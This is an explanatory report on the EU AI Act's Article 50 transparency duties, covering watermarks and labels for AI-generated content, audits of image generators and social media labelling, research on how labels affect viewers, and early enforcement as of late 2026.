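| Change made with AI | Provider's machine-readable mark | Deployer's visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Minor colour correction or noise reduction | Not required | Not normally required |
| Extending the edge of a background | Not required | Not normally required |
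| Removing a passer-by from a photograph | Required if it changes the meaning | Not normally required, but may be for a news photograph |
| Replacing a person's face | Required | Required if the result falsely appears authentic |
| Summarising a news article | Required | Required for published text on matters of public interest, without human review and editorial responsibility |

Beauty filters are still hard to classify. The European Commission says cosmetic adjustments may be minor, but it considers changes to someone's body shape or skin colour substantial enough to require marking. Many filters make small changes of both kinds. Product photographs are also difficult, since replacing the background is usually acceptable but making the product look more appealing may make the image a deepfake. Deployers have to judge such cases themselves, and an authority may later disagree.

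Sekwenz also wants people to be able to challenge mistaken labels, which can damage the reputation of authentic work. Philip Lee reports that the final code addresses reports of mislabelled content and requires correction without undue delay. That commitment applies only to signatories, and Article 50 does not prohibit labelling a genuine video as AI-made.

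## How were the transparency duties received, and do labels work?

In 2023, AI companies objected that the transparency rules were too hard to follow. By the time the duties took effect in August 2026, critics were asking whether watermarks spoil AI-written text and whether labels can protect democracy. Researchers have found that labels on AI content are now common on social media but often missing from deepfakes on sensitive subjects.

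### Could companies comply?

Knowledge Ecology International reported that some industry representatives, whom it did not name, called the transparency requirements in Parliament's June 2023 text "technically infeasible". The requirements covered labels on deepfakes and summaries of the copyrighted material used to train AI. The group itself saw the difficulty in the training data, because developers collect so much of it from the internet that they may be unable to identify every work. Labelling a deepfake is much easier, because Parliament gave that job to the person using the tool, who normally knows that the content is artificial.

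Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained more generally that the Commission's proposal "may be prohibitively difficult to comply with". OpenAI has since signed the marking section of the code of practice. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) found that ChatGPT images already carried C2PA metadata more than a year before the duty applied.

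The objection was stronger against the later duty to mark text, because no settled technique for doing so existed in 2023. By August 2026, Anthropic had announced a watermark for text from future versions of its Claude models. The method slightly influences the model's choice of words (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). It adds no hidden characters and does not identify the user. A detector can only estimate how likely it is that Claude helped write a text.

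Some critics replied that any interference with word choice must make the writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, a University of Sheffield professor who co-chaired the drafting of the code, answered that quality suffers only in very short texts. After discussions with major providers, the drafters set a threshold of 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words. Her co-chair Dino Pedreschi agreed, as did a Commission spokesperson, and Anthropic said the watermark had no practical effect on quality. All of them have a stake in the answer, so a blind comparison by outsiders would be better evidence. If providers leave texts below the threshold unmarked, most AI-written comments and social media posts will carry no watermark.

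### Can labels protect elections?

Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, argues that the duties help voters but cannot protect democracy by themselves. Voters need to know what they are looking at to judge their leaders, and people who stop believing anything they see may withdraw from politics. But a mark protects content only when it is generated, and a later screenshot or change of file format can break the record of where the content came from.

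Kovalchuk also points out that the Act can barely reach some people. Much of the disinformation aimed at European democracies comes from Russia and China, and a fine under EU law will not deter either government. Some developers also release their models for download (known as open-weight models), and anyone can run a modified copy on a private computer without marking its output.

Kovalchuk accepts that the rules can still restrict the commercial tools and platforms that such campaigns use, but considers the size of the effect an open question. The objection is persuasive as a reason to doubt that labels will stop a determined foreign state. It is weaker as a case against the duties, since they also cover domestic parties, advertising agencies and publishers, which can be identified and have money to lose.

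Uuk quoted two other commentators on what ordinary users will notice. Ashley Casovan, of the privacy professionals' association IAPP, doubted that people understood how much would change once they could see a verified symbol instead of guessing. Walter Pasquarelli, of the University of Cambridge, said that providers would need to work with platforms to display the marks, and the audits support his view.

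### How many image generators marked their output?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 widely used image generators before the duties applied. They found the tools through Google, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. With each tool they made at least two images, usually one of a PhD student and one of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. They then inspected the metadata, ran the available watermark detectors and read the documentation and any public code.

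Only 19 of the 50 tools (38%) used machine-readable marking, and five of those marked only some images. Eight of the ten tools from companies that ran their own models marked images, compared with 11 of the other 40. Twelve tools used metadata, which is easy to remove, and eight used an invisible watermark. Many apps built on models from Stability AI or Black Forest Labs showed no trace of the watermark those developers offer.

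Under Article 50, those app makers must handle the marking themselves, but this may be hard to enforce. Only three of the 40 tools that the researchers found outside Hugging Face had a provider listed in an EU country.

Nine tools put a visible label on the deepfake image, but five of them let users remove it, in some cases for a fee, which left four (8%) with a permanent label. This figure is a poor predictor of compliance because deployers are responsible for visible labels.

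### How much AI content do platforms label?

Article 50 places no labelling duty on platforms, but they decide whether most people ever learn what a provider's hidden mark contains. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research group AI Forensics, examined the top 30 TikTok and Instagram search results for hashtags such as #trump, #health and #history in Spain, Germany and Poland. The study took place in June 2025, fourteen months before the duties applied. Two people coded each post without seeing its labels.

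About a quarter of the TikTok results contained AI imagery. Of that content, 58% had no label or other disclosure in the first round of collection, and 41% had none in the second. On Instagram, the researchers found only 13 AI posts, three of which had labels. Creators had added all but one of the labels on TikTok, so labelling there depended almost entirely on their honesty.

A label can be lost when a video is reposted. A YouTube channel that specialises in artificial explosions published a video of a nuclear-style blast and disclosed that it was AI-made. Someone then posted it on TikTok without the disclosure, presenting it as real footage from Iran.

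*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study, carried out after the duties took effect. The researchers collected 10,722 posts from Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube at the end of August 2026. Most came from searches for words linked to public risks, such as "war", "migrants" and "politician", and the rest from searches for AI-related words such as "deepfake". The researchers coded a random sample of 500 posts by hand, using the Commission's July guidelines to decide what counted as a deepfake.

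The 400 sampled posts from the risk-related searches included 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample included fabricated war footage and many depictions of politicians. Those with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views.

The 33% does not measure compliance with Article 50, because the posts date back to August 2023, long before the duty applied, and some of the posters were probably exempt private individuals. The sample is also small, and the coders may have missed the most convincing fakes. Even with a detailed codebook, pairs of coders initially agreed only about 84% of the time on whether a post was a deepfake. Advertisers and broadcasters applying the same definition will probably disagree at least as often.

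A second test by Rijsbosch and colleagues removed much of this uncertainty. On 21 September they used ten AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and uploaded them to the four platforms. Fifteen of the files contained machine-readable signs that they were AI-generated. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

The table compares these results with a smaller test that Mantzarlis published in *Indicator* earlier in 2026. Mantzarlis used only tools from Meta, Google and OpenAI, so the comparison is rough at best.

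| Platform | Does it require creators to label realistic AI content? | Labelled in the earlier test | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes for video and audio, no for images | 14% | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| TikTok | Yes | About a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| X | No | Not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| YouTube | Yes | About half | 5 of 8 (63%) |

The platforms often missed existing marks. TikTok and YouTube, for example, did not label the OpenAI video, although it carried C2PA metadata. Most platforms also stripped the original metadata after upload, so copies downloaded and shared elsewhere carried less evidence than the provider had supplied. Marks that Google's and OpenAI's own detection tools could read generally survived. This supports the code's approach of combining metadata with a watermark in the content itself.

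Of 141 posts with AI-generated or 3D-rendered content, 31 had a visible disclosure in the picture itself rather than in a platform's label. In 14 of those 31, it was only a small Gemini logo in the corner. Viewers who do not know that Gemini is Google's AI model would not recognise it as a disclosure.

None of these audits covers the period after 2 December 2026, when the grace period for older generators ended. Repeating the upload test would show whether the deadline had an effect. The September results suggest that the deadline will help less than it should unless platforms read and preserve the marks.

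### What do labels do to viewers?

User studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues in the 2026 paper reached mixed results. Several, including *Labeling synthetic content* (2025) by Gamage and colleagues, found that labels can help people recognise AI content and can help counter misinformation. Höltervennhoff and colleagues (2026) found that users value labels and would like to see them on all AI content on social media, which is much more than Article 50 requires.

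Other research in the review found that labels do not cancel the harm AI content causes, a problem Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) addressed in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*. If an advertising agency labels a speech it invented for a politician as AI-generated, viewers may know that she never gave it and still think less of her. The agency would have met its duty under Article 50, and she would need another law to protect her reputation.

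Labels can also reduce belief in true claims. Article 50 creates this risk because its labels describe how content was made, not whether its message is accurate. A charity that illustrates a true report about a flood with a realistic AI image may have to label the image, and some readers may then doubt that the flood happened. Labelling only false content would avoid this, but someone would have to decide what was false, which is much more contentious than recording the use of AI.

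Labels also risk making unlabelled fakes more believable, because people who get used to seeing labels may take a missing one as a sign that content is real. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026) studied this possibility in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*. In the August 2026 sample, 29 of the 43 deepfakes from risk-related searches had no platform label, and the labels on the other 14 may have made those 29 more believable. This is a serious objection to partial labelling, but the better response is to label more deepfakes and teach the public that a missing label proves nothing. Article 4 does not provide for such teaching, since it does not extend to the general public.

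The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so it does not show whether labels do more good than harm overall. That probably depends on what share of deepfakes are labelled. If nearly all were, there would be few unlabelled ones for people to wrongly trust.

Labels may also reduce engagement. Pasquarelli pointed to evidence that engagement falls significantly once people know that media is AI-generated, and the review cites two 2026 studies reporting that it can decline. But Stanusch and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in engagement between labelled and unlabelled AI content on TikTok. They compared existing posts that differed in many other ways, which could have hidden a real effect. If labels do reduce views, creators who earn money from those views have a reason to leave the labels off, and a voluntary system will work worst where the audience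 is largest.

This research concerns images, video and other content, and offers little guidance on whether people share less, check more or trust less once a chatbot identifies itself. For now, the main argument for that notice is the principle that people should know whether they are talking to a machine.

### Has anyone enforced the duties?

No fine or formal complaint under Article 50 appears to have become public by early December 2026. Authorities have mostly been setting up enforcement systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced an online tool for people and companies to report providers that the AI Office supervises, and another for whistleblowers. The Commission added that effective enforcement would depend on national governments appointing authorities and giving them enough resources.

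Not every government was ready. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), a Danish newspaper article, reported on 6 August that Denmark had not yet named its national supervisor, so Danes had new rights to be told about AI but no national route for complaints. Poland's AI office began work on 28 October, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI内容强制“打标”今起生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news site report. The office can inspect companies, order them to correct breaches or stop using a system, and impose fines.

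At EU level, the AI Board discussed enforcement priorities and the transparency duties on 17 September. Brinsa (2026), in *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof*, compared the agenda to the operating plan of a regulator that already had cases to handle. The agenda is weak evidence of that, because a new regulator would need to discuss the same subjects before opening its first case. On 16 November, the AI Office also briefed the Act's Advisory Forum on its enforcement work (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The same issue covered the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which concerned safety incidents, not labels or marks. Civil society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

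The lack of fines is weak evidence of how many companies comply, because the duties had applied for only four months and the marking duty had covered older generators for only a few days. Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, notes that the lower ceiling on fines for missing marks also covers small mid-caps, which are companies somewhat larger than small and medium-sized ones. 凤凰网 reported that common technical standards for marking and detection were still in preparation that day, so the first disputes may well be about what counts as an adequate mark.
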